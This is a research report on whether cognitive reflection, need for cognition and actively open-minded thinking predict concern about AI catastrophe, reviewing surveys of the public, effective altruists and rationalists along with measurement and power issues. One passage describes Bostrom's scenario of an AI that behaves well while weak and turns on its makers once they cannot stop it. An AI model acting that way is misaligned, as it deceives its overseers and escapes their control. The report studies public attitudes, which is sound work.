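These experiments didn't test the central part of Baron's idea. In the first two, participants had no favourite answer to defend. In the third, the facts came in random order, so nobody could choose to look for evidence against their own prediction.

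### One trait or several?

The three measures don't correlate strongly with one another, which suggests that they don't capture a single trait. The first column of figures comes from the 183 people in Haran and colleagues' first experiment, and the second from other studies.

| Pair of measures | Haran and colleagues | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking | .36 | .33 |
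| CRT and actively open-minded thinking | .30 | .27 |
| CRT and need for cognition | .30 | .20 |

The .27 is from Welsh and the .20 is from Thomson and Oppenheimer, both cited earlier in this report. The .33 is from a 2023 questionnaire on four thinking styles.

The highest of these correlations is .36, so one measure explains at most 13% of the variance in the other. Imprecise scales lower the correlation, but not by enough for the two scales to be measuring the same trait. If the consistencies were .61 and .94, as in the studies above, the underlying correlation would be about .47. Holding CRT scores constant reduces the correlation between need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking only from .36 to .29, so the overlap is not simply a matter of ability.

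Psychologists developed the 2023 questionnaire to try to settle the matter. They pooled 265 statements from 15 scales and kept those that had at least a moderate correlation with the CRT. After several more studies, 24 statements remained, in four sets of six. One set measures actively open-minded thinking. Another measures a preference for effortful thinking and comes entirely from the need for cognition scale. The other two measure trust in intuition and a tendency to see truth in black and white. In a new sample of about 400 Americans, a model with four related thinking styles fitted the answers well (.94 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit), while a model with one general style fitted badly (.45).

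The styles also predicted different things. Belief in conspiracy theories correlated at -.48 with actively open-minded thinking and at -.25 with a preference for effortful thinking, though most of the second correlation disappeared when the analysis included all four styles. Happiness correlated at .27 with a preference for effortful thinking and at -.13 with actively open-minded thinking. In a second study, of about 1,100 Americans, false beliefs about COVID-19 correlated at -.58 with actively open-minded thinking, -.41 with a preference for effortful thinking and -.30 with the CRT. The psychologists began by selecting statements that correlate with the CRT, which probably made the styles look more alike than they are.

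Lau and colleagues gave all three measures to the same people, along with a new scale of how critically they use AI tools, including whether they check an AI's sources and think about the ethical problems it might cause. Scores on the new scale correlated at .36 with need for cognition and at .20 with actively open-minded thinking. They had no reliable relation with the CRT-2, and the estimate was slightly negative. Part of this difference may come from the method, since people who describe themselves favourably on one questionnaire tend to do so on others, whereas the CRT-2 scores people on whether they answer riddles correctly.

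Need for cognition and actively open-minded thinking are different traits that overlap modestly. If a survey finds that concern about AI catastrophe is unrelated to need for cognition, it could still be related to actively open-minded thinking.

### Claiming a virtue

Most people agree that people should listen to evidence. In Pennycook and colleagues' first study, 375 Americans averaged 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and only 19% were at or below the midpoint. It is easy to agree, and some of the high scorers presumably ignore unwelcome evidence as much as anyone does. Exaggeration can't be the whole explanation for high scores, because high scorers in Haran and colleagues' experiments did look again more often. But it could be a serious problem in groups that prize open-mindedness. Effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning, can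 easily tell which answers their community admires.

One remedy is to measure what people do, which is the aim of *The Ideological Turing Test*. In such a test, people argue for a view they reject, and supporters of that view judge the result. Someone who has listened carefully to the other side should do better. But verbal skill would also help, so the test may bring back the problem of separating thinking style from ability.

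The wording of the statements can also mislead. Stanovich and Toplak warn that contamination of questionnaires is a growing danger as researchers extend the idea to subjects such as ideology and misinformation. In the 2023 questionnaire, for example, actively open-minded thinking correlated at -.49 with religious belief. But five of the questionnaire's six statements contain the word "believe" or "beliefs", and a religious person may take them to be about faith. That person could then get a low score even if they readily change their mind about diets, cars and politicians.

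According to *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* (Dolan, 2026), Stanovich and Toplak avoid the word in their 13 statements for this reason. They write instead that people should consider evidence against their "opinions" and revise their "conclusions".

### Open-mindedness and liberalism

Stanovich estimates that actively open-minded thinking correlates at about .35 with political liberalism. Pennycook and colleagues also found that high scorers were more liberal. High scorers were more likely to accept that humans are warming the planet and to reject traditional moral values, but also more likely to support free speech on college campuses. A sceptic could suspect that the scale measures liberal attitudes rather than open-mindedness. Conservatives may value loyalty to their convictions more, and valuing it lowers a person's score.

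Stanovich replies that liberalism and open-mindedness are separate traits that overlap. Dolan describes a survey in which Stanovich and Toplak gave their 13 statements to 682 US adults and found that the traits diverged in several places. Liberals were more likely than others to endorse left-wing authoritarianism and political violence, while open-minded people were less likely to. The survey also included nine claims picked to appeal to liberals but lacking strong factual support, such as that prestigious universities conspire to keep out minority students. Liberals tended to agree with these claims, and open-minded people tended to reject them. Stanovich concludes that actively open-minded thinking "comprises the 'good' part of liberalism", and that liberalism without it brings no advantage in reasoning.

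If the scale simply measured liberalism, high scorers should have accepted the nine claims, so the reply answers the simplest version of the objection. It is less convincing on whether the scale is fair to conservatives, because the survey had no matching set of claims likely to appeal to conservatives, and the researchers themselves decided which claims lacked support.

For a survey about AI, the more practical worry is that politics could produce a correlation between open-mindedness and concern. In YouGov's poll of September 2026, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious. Suppose that liberalism correlates at .20 with concern about catastrophe and at .35 with actively open-minded thinking. Politics alone would then produce this correlation between open-mindedness and concern:

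.35 × .20 = .07

That correlation would be statistically significant in a large poll, but a correlation of .20 would need some further explanation. Researchers can check by comparing people who share the same politics. This comparison is also useful because actively open-minded thinking tends to predict beliefs better among liberals. In the American study of COVID-19, its correlation with false beliefs was -.66 among liberals and -.38 among conservatives. If AI follows the same pattern, a single figure for the whole population would understate the strength of the relationship among liberals and overstate it among conservatives.

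## Evidence from the general public

No published survey of the general public appears to report how concern about AI catastrophe correlates with cognitive reflection, need for cognition or actively open-minded thinking. Several surveys have asked people about both their personality and AI, but most measured other traits or asked about something milder than catastrophe, such as whether AI is useful. One large survey measured need for cognition and asked about existential threats, but for a different purpose.

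### A German survey with both measures

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 German adults to find out whether they would join organised political discussions in which AI does some of the moderator's work, such as summarising what people say. As possible influences on willingness to take part, they measured need for cognition with four statements and the perceived risks of AI with five. People rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7.

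| Statement about AI, shortened | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity | 4.91 |
| As AI takes over decisions, we risk losing control over our lives | 4.78 |
| AI will help political parties manipulate voters | 4.61 |
| Military AI can lead to unintended conflicts | 4.47 |
| AI is likely to cause widespread unemployment | 4.16 |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch do not report whether need for cognition correlated with any of these five ratings or with their average. They used both measures to predict interest in joining a discussion. People with a higher need for cognition were more interested, but this doesn't show how they see AI. The data are online, so another researcher could calculate the missing correlation.

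The average of all five ratings would be a poor measure of concern about catastrophe. Someone who completely agrees about jobs, elections, war and losing control, but thinks talk of existential threats is nonsense, would score:

(4 × 7 + 1) / 5 = 5.8

That is well above the sample's average of 4.58. The statement about existential threats is a better measure on its own, although it is easy to agree with. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% might agree completely that "unchecked" AI "could" pose such threats.

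A positive correlation in these data could also come from people who tend to agree with every statement. In the German survey, this habit would raise both scores, because agreeing with any of the nine statements raises a score. On the Swedish scale described earlier, it lowers the need for cognition score. Some German respondents were not reading closely. In the main survey and its small pilot, 342 people failed an attention check hidden in a grid of statements, but Jungherr and Rauchfleisch excluded only the 102 who failed at least two of three checks.

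### Surveys of other traits

Wissing and Reinhard (2018) measured concern about catastrophe much better in a study of 325 people. They used scenarios from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI becomes more capable of deceiving people as it becomes more intelligent. In the best-known version, the AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once they can no longer stop it. Participants rated the scenarios' plausibility and estimated their probability. They answered separate questions about the risks of narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks).

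Wissing and Reinhard tested the Dark Triad traits of Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people), narcissism and psychopathy, and the Big Five traits of openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Machiavellianism and psychopathy predicted the perceived risk of narrow AI even after the researchers accounted for the Big Five and the overlap among the Dark Triad traits. The Dark Triad was also associated with the perceived risk of Bostrom's scenarios, but only among people who said they knew something about machine learning.

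Perhaps people who had never thought about the subject answered almost at random, which would hide any association. But testing subgroups also makes a chance finding more likely. Because the scenarios were about deception, a link with Machiavellianism may not extend to other ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A researcher could test cognitive reflection by keeping the scenarios and replacing the Dark Triad measure with the CRT.

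In *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Guingrich and Graziano asked whether people in the United States believe that AI is very bad, will take over the world or will replace people. According to PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, views of AI's large-scale impact were related to agreeableness, neuroticism, loneliness and familiarity with technology, none of which is a thinking style.

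### Accepting AI and believing its predictions

The clearest result for need for cognition is about acceptance of AI. In *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI*, Rahman, AlShakhsi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 316 people in the UK and 323 in an Arab sample. They described situations that varied in whether people could choose an alternative to AI and whether AI was already widely used. They scored acceptance, which covered benefits to the respondent and to society, separately from fear, which covered ethical concerns and risks.

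People with a higher need for cognition were more accepting of AI. Neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, was the main trait linked to fear. Personality mattered less than Rahman and colleagues had expected, so the link with need for cognition is probably modest. "Ethical concerns and risks" is a broad category, and someone could score high on fear because of privacy concerns alone.

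Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, studied whether people believe what an AI tells them about themselves. Their 238 participants played a simulated investment game and then read invented predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI, astrology or a personality test. Participants rated how valid, reliable, useful and personal each prediction seemed, from 1 to 7.

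The researchers combined scores on the CRT-2 and a six-statement need for cognition scale into one measure of thinking style. For each extra point on this measure, people rated the AI's predictions 0.13 points more valid, but the margin of error ran from -0.01 to 0.26, so there may be no relationship. Ratings of usefulness hardly varied with thinking style. Combining the two tests could have hidden opposite effects, which would cancel out if people who enjoy thinking were more impressed by the AI and people who did well on the CRT-2 were less impressed.

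People who believed the AI's predictions also tended to believe the astrological ones and to hold paranormal beliefs. This is indirectly relevant to concern about catastrophe, because expecting AI to take over requires believing that it can do remarkable things, and some people may believe that because they believe remarkable things in general. But believing a made-up prediction about one's investments is very different from expecting extinction.

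*The Intentional Stance Test-2* measured whether people explain a robot's behaviour by its intentions, another belief that could matter. Need for cognition correlated at .22 and .26 with the two scores for this belief, but at only -.03 with finding robots disturbing. Closed-mindedness also correlated with the two scores, at .20 and .25. It is hard to see why enjoying thought and being closed-minded would have the same effect, so some of these correlations probably come from people who agree with most statements. The results are therefore only weak evidence that people who enjoy thinking can see machines as having goals without being frightened by them.

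*Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* (Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2026) examined attitudes to ChatGPT in Serbia and Germany, including the view that it is an existential threat. In this paper, "NFC" stands for need for cognitive closure (a wish for firm answers and a dislike of ambiguity), so its NFC results are not evidence about need for cognition, which has the same abbreviation.

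### Why acceptance and concern can rise together

People can be both enthusiastic about AI and afraid of it, so even if people with a high need for cognition are more accepting of AI, they may not be less worried about catastrophe. In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) asked 159 Americans about the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. One of their seven statements about fear was about AI becoming uncontrollable. Fear correlated at -.30 with a favourable attitude to AI. With a correlation of that size, about 40% of the people in the more favourable half would also be in the more fearful half.

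One reason is that excitement and fear can both come from expecting AI to become very powerful. Suppose that acceptance and concern each depend on two beliefs. One is how capable a person expects AI to become, and the other is how far they trust people to keep it under control:

acceptance = capability + trust
concern = capability - trust

Suppose also that the two beliefs are unrelated. Acceptance and concern will then correlate at -.30, as in the American survey, if differences in expected capability make up 35% of the variance in each and differences in trust make up 65%:

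.35 - .65 = -.30

If need for cognition correlated at .30 with one of the two beliefs and were unrelated to the other, the results would depend on which belief it correlated with.

| Need for cognition correlates at .30 with | Correlation with acceptance | Correlation with concern |
|---|---|---|
| Expected capability | .30 × √.35 = .18 | .18 |
| Trust | .30 × √.65 = .24 | -.24 |

In both cases, people with a higher need for cognition are more accepting of AI, as Rahman and colleagues found. But they are more concerned about catastrophe in the first case and less in the second. Real attitudes are more complicated, but the example shows why we can't infer even the direction of a correlation with concern from a correlation with acceptance.

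A survey could distinguish the two cases by asking about capability and control separately. For example, it could ask whether AI will outperform people at nearly every job by 2040, and then whether people could switch such an AI off.

### Education, gender, politics, knowledge and use

If a survey found a correlation between thinking style and concern about catastrophe, something else might explain it. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey that is useful for checking other explanations. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, asked 403 Americans how worried they were about 16 possible problems with AI. The survey didn't measure thinking style, but it included superintelligence, described as an AI that far surpasses human abilities and gains the power to shape civilisation. Superintelligence ranked 13th of the 16 in average concern, below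 misinformation, scams and job losses.

The next table compares this survey with the one by Coelho and colleagues, which measures fear more directly but has a much smaller sample.

| Possible explanation | Correlation with fear of the singularity (159 people) | Average concern about 16 AI problems (403 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Education | -.04 | No significant effect |
| Gender | Women more fearful (.27 on a rank-based measure) | Women slightly more concerned |
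| Political orientation | .11 | No significant effect |
| Knowledge | .14 for having no programming skills | -.06 for self-rated knowledge of AI |
| Use of AI | -.11 | Not tested |
| Religion or spirituality | .15 for religiosity | Spiritual people slightly more concerned |

In the middle column, which shows the results for fear, only the gender difference is statistically significant. With 159 people, a real correlation of .10 would usually go undetected, so the other results do not rule out small effects.

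Together, the personal characteristics that Clearer Thinking tested, including age and income, explained 8% of the variance in average concern. Spirituality was the only characteristic with a correlation above .15 with concern about superintelligence alone, at .20. Travis M. suggests that spiritual people may be more inclined to think about moral or existential questions. Another possible explanation is that some people expect the world to end whatever the cause. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that belief in the end of the world is common in North America, and that people who think humans will soon cause it see greater risk in global threats.

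To create a false link between thinking style and concern, a characteristic has to be related to both. Education looks like a weak candidate, because it had little or no relation to concern in either survey. Gender is a stronger one. Men tend to score higher on the original CRT, and women were more fearful of the singularity. If being a woman correlated at -.20 with CRT scores and at .20 with fear, gender alone would produce this correlation between the two:

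-.20 × .20 = -.04

A correlation that small would not matter much, and using the CRT-2 should make it smaller still.

Politics had little effect in either survey. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also concluded from a national survey that AI was not a polarised issue, although Democrats and Republicans differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. YouGov found a wide gap between the parties in September 2026, so this may be changing. Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. In Serbia, Jovančević and colleagues found that more authoritarian men were more negative about ChatGPT, while more authoritarian women were more positive.

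The evidence about knowledge is mixed. In the Clearer Thinking survey, people who said they knew more about AI were neither more nor less concerned. But in the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), the 98 students who had taken a computer science class on AI were more likely to agree with the CAIS statement than the 175 who had not. The class may have persuaded them, or students who already took AI seriously may have been more likely to enrol. The different questions in the two surveys could also explain the different results, because knowledge could make people more worried about extinction and less worried about chatbots writing essays, leaving their average concern unchanged.

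People who enjoy thinking might fear AI less because they use it more. Coelho and colleagues found that people who used AI more had a more favourable attitude to it (a correlation of .23), but the correlation between use and fear was only -.11 and could be due to chance. If need for cognition correlated with use at .20, the effect of use on fear would produce a correlation between need for cognition and fear of only about -.02.

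Holding all of these characteristics constant can hide a real effect. Suppose that people with a high need for cognition read more about AI, and that what they read makes them worried. Their thinking style would then cause their worry by increasing their knowledge. A researcher who compared only people with equal knowledge would find no correlation and might wrongly conclude that thinking style makes no difference. Holding gender constant doesn't create this problem, because enjoying hard thought can't change a person's gender. It makes sense to report the correlation both with and without knowledge and use of AI held constant.

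A correlation between cognitive reflection and worry about superintelligence could also reflect unease with AI in general. In the Clearer Thinking survey, people who worried about one AI problem tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between pairs of concerns was .48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variance in the answers. If cognitive reflection correlated at -.15 with worry about superintelligence, it might correlate just as strongly with worry about low-quality AI articles. A researcher can test this by checking whether the correlation with worry about superintelligence remains among people with the same average level of concern about the other 15 problems.

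### How unreliable measures hide a correlation

A weak correlation may also be a sign of poor measurement. Reliability is the share of the variance in a score that reflects real differences between people rather than random error. It runs from 0 to 1, and researchers often estimate it from internal consistency. The earlier examples of shrinkage assumed a perfect measure of concern, but random error in that measure shrinks the correlation too:

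observed r = true r × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between actively open-minded thinking and catastrophe concern is .20. The seven-statement scale by Haran and colleagues had an internal consistency of .70 in *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*. If a single question about extinction has a reliability of .50, the survey will show:

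.20 × √(.70 × .50) = .12

The .50 is an assumption, since these surveys did not ask people the same question about extinction twice. But it is plausible. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's five risk statements had an internal consistency of .83 together. A standard formula converts this to the figure for one typical statement:

.83 / (5 - 4 × .83) = .49

An open request for a probability could be less reliable still, given how much people's answers depend on whether they use percentages or odds.

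The choice of thinking measure matters less than the reliability of the question about extinction. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* gave several tests to the same people and found an internal consistency of .77 for need for cognition and .57 for a five-problem version of the CRT. If both had a true correlation of .20 with concern, and the measure of concern had a reliability of .50, the correlations observed in the survey would be about .12 for need for cognition and .11 for the CRT. Even a perfect measure of thinking style would give only .14, because most of the shrinkage comes from the question about extinction.

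Asking more questions about catastrophe would help most. Five questions with a combined reliability of .83 would raise the observed correlation with actively open-minded thinking from .12 to .15. All five would have to be about catastrophe, because adding questions about jobs and elections would also make the average more reliable, but it would no longer measure concern about catastrophe alone.

Researchers sometimes estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. This does not remove uncertainty due to chance. In a survey of 300 people, an observed correlation of .06 has a 95% confidence interval of about -.05 to .17. With reliabilities of .70 and .50, the corrected estimate is .10, and the interval widens to about -.09 to .29. The formula also assumes that errors are random. It can't correct for people who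 agree with every statement, because their errors on the two measures are related and can make the correlation larger.

### How many people a survey needs

Small correlations require large samples. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result if the correlation they expect is real, which they call 80% power. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of people needed is approximately:

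n = (2.80 / z)² + 3

Here z is the inverse hyperbolic tangent of the correlation r, which is almost the same as r when r is small. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance threshold, and 0.84, for 80% power. For a correlation of .10, z is .1003, and the required sample is about 783 people.

| Observed correlation | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| .05 | 3,138 |
| .10 | 783 |
| .20 | 194 |
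| .30 | 85 |

The number of people a survey needs depends on the correlation that remains after unreliable measures shrink it. A researcher who expects a true correlation of .20 might recruit 194 people, but if unreliable measures reduce it to .12, the survey needs about 560. Asking five good questions about catastrophe instead of one would lower that to about 340. If the true correlation is only .10, the same unreliable measures would reduce it to .06, and the survey would need more than 2,200 people.

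By this standard, most of the surveys above are too small to find weak correlations, even if they had included the right questions.

| Survey | People | Smallest correlation it had an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|---|
| Jungherr and Rauchfleisch | 1,850 | .07 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 639 | .11 |
| Travis M. | 403 | .14 |
| Wissing and Reinhard | 325 | .15 |
| Lee and colleagues | 238 | .18 |
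| Coelho and colleagues | 159 | .22 |

The German survey is large enough to detect even a weak correlation between need for cognition and agreement that AI could pose existential threats. A correlation close to zero would therefore be fairly good evidence against anything more than a weak relationship, at least for that statement in Germany.

Comparing correlations between groups takes many more people. One prediction described earlier is that the correlation is stronger among people who have heard the argument for AI risk. If the observed correlation were .20 among those people and .10 among everyone else, a survey would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

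## Evidence from effective altruists and rationalists

Thinking style may predict concern about AI risk better among effective altruists and rationalists than among the general public, since almost all of them have heard the argument for AI risk. Reducing AI risk is a leading cause among effective altruists. Rationalists, who try to reason better and whose community formed around the website LessWrong and related blogs, were worrying about AI long before ChatGPT.

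Effective altruists and rationalists could score higher than other people on measures of thinking style even if the highest scorers among them are no more worried about AI than the rest. Donations show that a difference between groups may not hold within one. Effective altruists enjoy hard thinking more than most people do and give away much more of their income. But among people who reported a donation in the 2018 Effective Altruism Survey, those with a higher need for cognition gave slightly less, after controlling for age, sex and income.

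### Do members score higher than other people?

Effective altruists scored higher on need for cognition than both an American and a British comparison group. The 2018 survey included four statements from the scale, and the 1,511 people who rated them averaged 4.35 out of 5. The researchers knew of no norms for this short version, so they compared the scores with those of American and British people who had rated the same four statements as part of the full scale. Most of the effective altruists were men, who tend to score higher, but the researchers doubted that this explained the whole gap. The statements were also in an optional section of the survey, and people who enjoy thinking may be more willing to answer extra questions.

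Two later studies recruited comparison groups. Matti Wilks, Jessica McCurdy and Paul Bloom compared 294 donors who had pledged at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can with 240 people from the same six countries (described in Kara-Yakoubian, 2024, *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity*). Giving What We Can is closely tied to effective altruism. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared 119 effective altruists with 176 demographically similar people.

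| Measure | Giving What We Can donors, compared with others | Effective altruists, compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | Higher | Higher |
| Actively open-minded thinking | Higher | No significant difference |
| CRT | Not reported | Higher |
| Harder problems that test for common errors of judgment | Not reported | Higher |

The two studies found different results for actively open-minded thinking. Law and colleagues may have missed a small difference, since groups of 119 and 176 give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about a third of a standard deviation, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. Wilks and colleagues matched their groups by country but did not measure income or social class, so the donors may have scored higher because they were better off or better educated, not because they were more altruistic.

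The results from Law and colleagues give little support to the earlier worry that effective altruists might exaggerate their open-mindedness because their community admires it. Exaggeration should have raised their open-mindedness scores above everyone else's, but their scores were no higher. They also rated their own reasoning ability no higher than other people rated theirs, although they solved more of the problems.

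Neither study shows whether thinking style makes effective altruists care about AI, and moral attitudes are a strong rival explanation. A separate set of surveys measured "expansive altruism", a willingness to spend one's own time or money helping others, even distant strangers, and "effectiveness-focus", a willingness to choose the option that does the most good over more appealing ones. Of 226 effective altruists, 81% averaged at least 5 out of 7 on both scales, compared with 14% of Americans recruited online. One item on the altruism scale is that we should put a lot of emphasis on people who will live thousands of years from now. Someone who agrees with that has a reason to work on preventing extinction whatever their CRT score, even if they think extinction is unlikely.

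### Thinking style and priorities within the movement

The same 2018 survey provides the closest thing to a test among members. Respondents rated how much priority effective altruists should give to various causes. The researchers averaged the ratings for four long-term causes (AI, pandemics, nuclear security and other existential risks), then subtracted the average for global poverty and mental health. A high score meant a person favoured the long-term causes.

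This score had weak negative correlations with three traits. People favoured long-term causes less if they felt more concern for people in trouble (empathic concern), more often imagined how things look to others (perspective taking), or searched longer for alternatives before making a choice. No other correlation, including the one with need for cognition, was statistically significant once the researchers held age and sex constant. The survey did not measure cognitive reflection or actively open-minded thinking.

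The result is weak evidence that open-minded members care less about the long term. Searching for alternatives sounds like part of actively open-minded thinking, but three of the five statements are about reading the whole menu in a restaurant or shopping around, which people can do without ever looking for evidence against their own beliefs.

The result for need for cognition is also weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because AI was only one of four causes in the average. Suppose that need for cognition correlates at .20 with the priority people give to AI, and not at all with the priority they give to the other five causes. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose too that the six ratings have equal spreads and are unrelated to one another. The correlation with the combined score is then:

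(.20 × 1/4) / √(4 × (1/4)² + 2 × (1/2)²) = .05 / .87 = .06

Because the researchers tested many traits, they required stronger evidence for each one. With about 1,500 people, they would probably have missed a correlation of .06. Given the survey's results, need for cognition is unlikely to be strongly linked to favouring long-term causes as a whole, but it could easily be modestly linked to favouring AI causes in particular.

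Priorities also differ from concern about catastrophe. A member may put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% but prioritize malaria nets over AI because they think nobody knows how to reduce that risk. Researchers could separate the two by also asking for a probability, but later surveys in the series left out the personality questions for lack of space.

### Students new to the ideas

Thinking style might affect who becomes an effective altruist. The researchers who developed the scales for expansive altruism and effectiveness-focus also surveyed 96 undergraduates through New York University's business school. Only 8% said they had heard of effective altruism. The students read a short summary of its ideas, said how far they agreed, and completed an actively open-minded thinking scale.

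| Actively open-minded thinking and | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with effective altruism | .10 | -.10 to .29 |
| Interest in learning more | .12 | -.08 to .31 |
| Effectiveness-focus | .24 | .04 to .42 |
| Expansive altruism | .05 | -.15 to .25 |

Open-minded students were somewhat more willing to put effectiveness first, but they were not clearly more attracted to effective altruism. The interval for agreement ranges from a small negative correlation to a fairly substantial positive one. Open-mindedness also correlated at .30 with openness to changing careers, but with this many correlations in a small sample, one or two may be due to chance. The students' moral attitudes predicted agreement better, with correlations of .46 for expansive altruism and .35 for effectiveness-focus.

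The researchers suggest that attitudes to evidence may matter less when people first meet the ideas than later, when they engage more deeply and have to choose between causes. This is plausible because it takes little open-mindedness to agree that charities should do as much good as possible, whereas putting AI ahead of malaria means accepting a longer argument with a stranger conclusion. But the researchers followed nobody beyond the first encounter, so they couldn't test this suggestion. If it's right, actively open-minded thinking should correlate more strongly with concern about AI among committed members than among newcomers.

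### Reader surveys

Rationalists have surveyed themselves since 2009, and their 2012 survey included both reasoning problems and a question about AI. *2012 survey results*, which the blogger Scott Alexander posted on LessWrong under the name Yvain, covers 1,195 people. Respondents chose the disaster they thought most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. "Unfriendly AI" came third, with 13.5%, behind bioengineered pandemics (23%) and environmental collapse (14.5%).

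The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, contributed five questions about common errors. One of them, like the CRT questions, has a tempting wrong answer. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people answer that it "cannot be determined", because they don't know whether Anne is married. The correct answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried, and if she isn't, Jack is a married person looking at her.

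| Question | LessWrong readers | People in earlier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? | 46% correct | 13% correct |
| Does a small or a large hospital have more days when over 60% of babies are girls? (The small one, because small samples vary more.) | 84% correct | 22% correct |
| Would you rather have $55 today or $75 in 60 days? | 92% chose to wait | About half chose to wait |

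Readers did much better than the people in the earlier studies, most of whom were students. Intelligence may not explain all of the difference. When the analyst projected the results down to an IQ of 100, readers were still predicted to do better. But 100 is far below the average of about 138 among readers who reported an IQ, so the projection is uncertain.

Nobody appears to have published the correlation between these reasoning questions and the choice of AI. About 1,100 people answered at least one of the five, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about .08. The question about disasters would still be a poor measure of concern, because someone who picked bioengineered pandemics may also have been very worried about AI. The question was also not about extinction, and one reader who had picked pandemics said he would have answered differently if it had been.

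Readers did analyse the data in other ways, and one result is loosely relevant. Many rationalists favour the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. People who could solve the Schrödinger equation, which is central to quantum mechanics, gave many-worlds an average probability of 54.3%. People who couldn't gave it 51.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Being able to solve the equation made little difference to whether people accepted an unusual conclusion that was popular in their community. But this is a technical skill, and it may have no particular connection to concern about AI.

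Later surveys have been less useful. The 2024 LessWrong survey had 279 respondents and tested for the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Half of the respondents gave separate probabilities for two political events, and the other half gave a probability for both happening. This can show whether readers as a group make the mistake, but it doesn't give each person a score that could be correlated with their concern about AI. The survey also asked about global catastrophes in general. *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) invited readers to take the next survey, partly to find out what makes people more rational, but no results on thinking style and AI seem to have followed.

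A far larger survey of readers of Scott Alexander's current blog, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), covers 5,975 people but reports no reasoning test or thinking-style scale alongside views on AI risk. About 5,500 of them allowed Alexander to publish their answers. A future survey of that size could detect a correlation as small as .04 if it measured both thinking style or reasoning and concern about AI risk.

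Such a survey would mix members with outsiders, which can create a correlation by itself. In 2025, 13% of Astral Codex Ten's readers identified as rationalists, 44% "sorta" did and 44% did not. Imagine a sample in which half the people are rationalists, who score half a standard deviation higher on need for cognition than the others and are a full standard deviation more concerned about AI. Even if the two are unrelated within each half, the sample as a whole will show this correlation:

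(1/4 × .5 × 1) / √((1 + 1/4 × .5²) × (1 + 1/4 × 1²)) = .11

An analyst should therefore calculate the correlation separately for rationalists and for everyone else.

### When members score alike

If nearly all the members of a community enjoy hard thinking, range restriction can have the opposite effect and hide a real relationship, much as it could among the MIT students described earlier. The reduction is easy to calculate if a straight line describes the relationship and people's answers scatter around it equally in both groups. With u for the spread of the trait among members as a share of its spread in the public, the formula is:

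r among members = u × r / √(1 - r² + u² × r²)

For a correlation of .20 in the public and a community whose spread is 60% as wide:

.60 × .20 / √(1 - .04 + .0144) = .12

| Spread among members, compared with the public | Correlation among members | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | .20 | 194 |
| 80% | .16 | About 300 |
| 60% | .12 | About 530 |
| 40% | .08 | About 1,200 |

No one has measured need for cognition in the same way among effective altruists and a representative sample of the public, so the difference in spread is unknown. As a rough guide, the spread of effectiveness-focus scores among effective altruists was 73% of that among Americans recruited online. Rationalists are probably more alike in ability. The 73 people who reported an SAT score out of 1600 in the 2024 LessWrong survey averaged 1,493, with a standard deviation of 90 points, less than half that of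 all test-takers. Rationalists' CRT scores could have a similarly narrow spread, since the CRT correlates with the SAT.

The scales can make this worse. In the 2018 survey, the average need for cognition score was only about one standard deviation below the maximum of 5. Many members who differ in how much they enjoy thinking must therefore have got the same or nearly the same score. Harder statements would separate them better.

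Range restriction lowers the correlation but leaves the slope unchanged. If the public's estimate of the chance of extinction rises by two percentage points with each extra point of need for cognition, the estimates of effective altruists and rationalists will do the same. Researchers who study a community should therefore report the slope as well as the correlation, because the slope allows a fairer comparison with other groups.

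A community can also be more varied than the public in some ways. Law and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the share of income donated was 18 percentage points among effective altruists and 5 in the comparison group. Views on AI may vary widely too, because the movement includes people who work full-time on AI risk and others who joined to fight malaria. Law and colleagues also found that the correlations of reasoning measures with impartial and effective altruism tended to be strongest among the effective altruists, even though range restriction might have weakened them there. This shows that correlations within the movement need not be small, although the result isn't about AI.

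### Joining for either reason

Studying only members of these communities can distort the correlation if both thinking style and concern about AI affect who joins. Suppose some people join because they love careful reasoning, and others because they are worried about AI. A member who isn't especially reflective then probably joined because of worry about AI. Reflection and worry will therefore correlate negatively among members, even if they are unrelated in the public.

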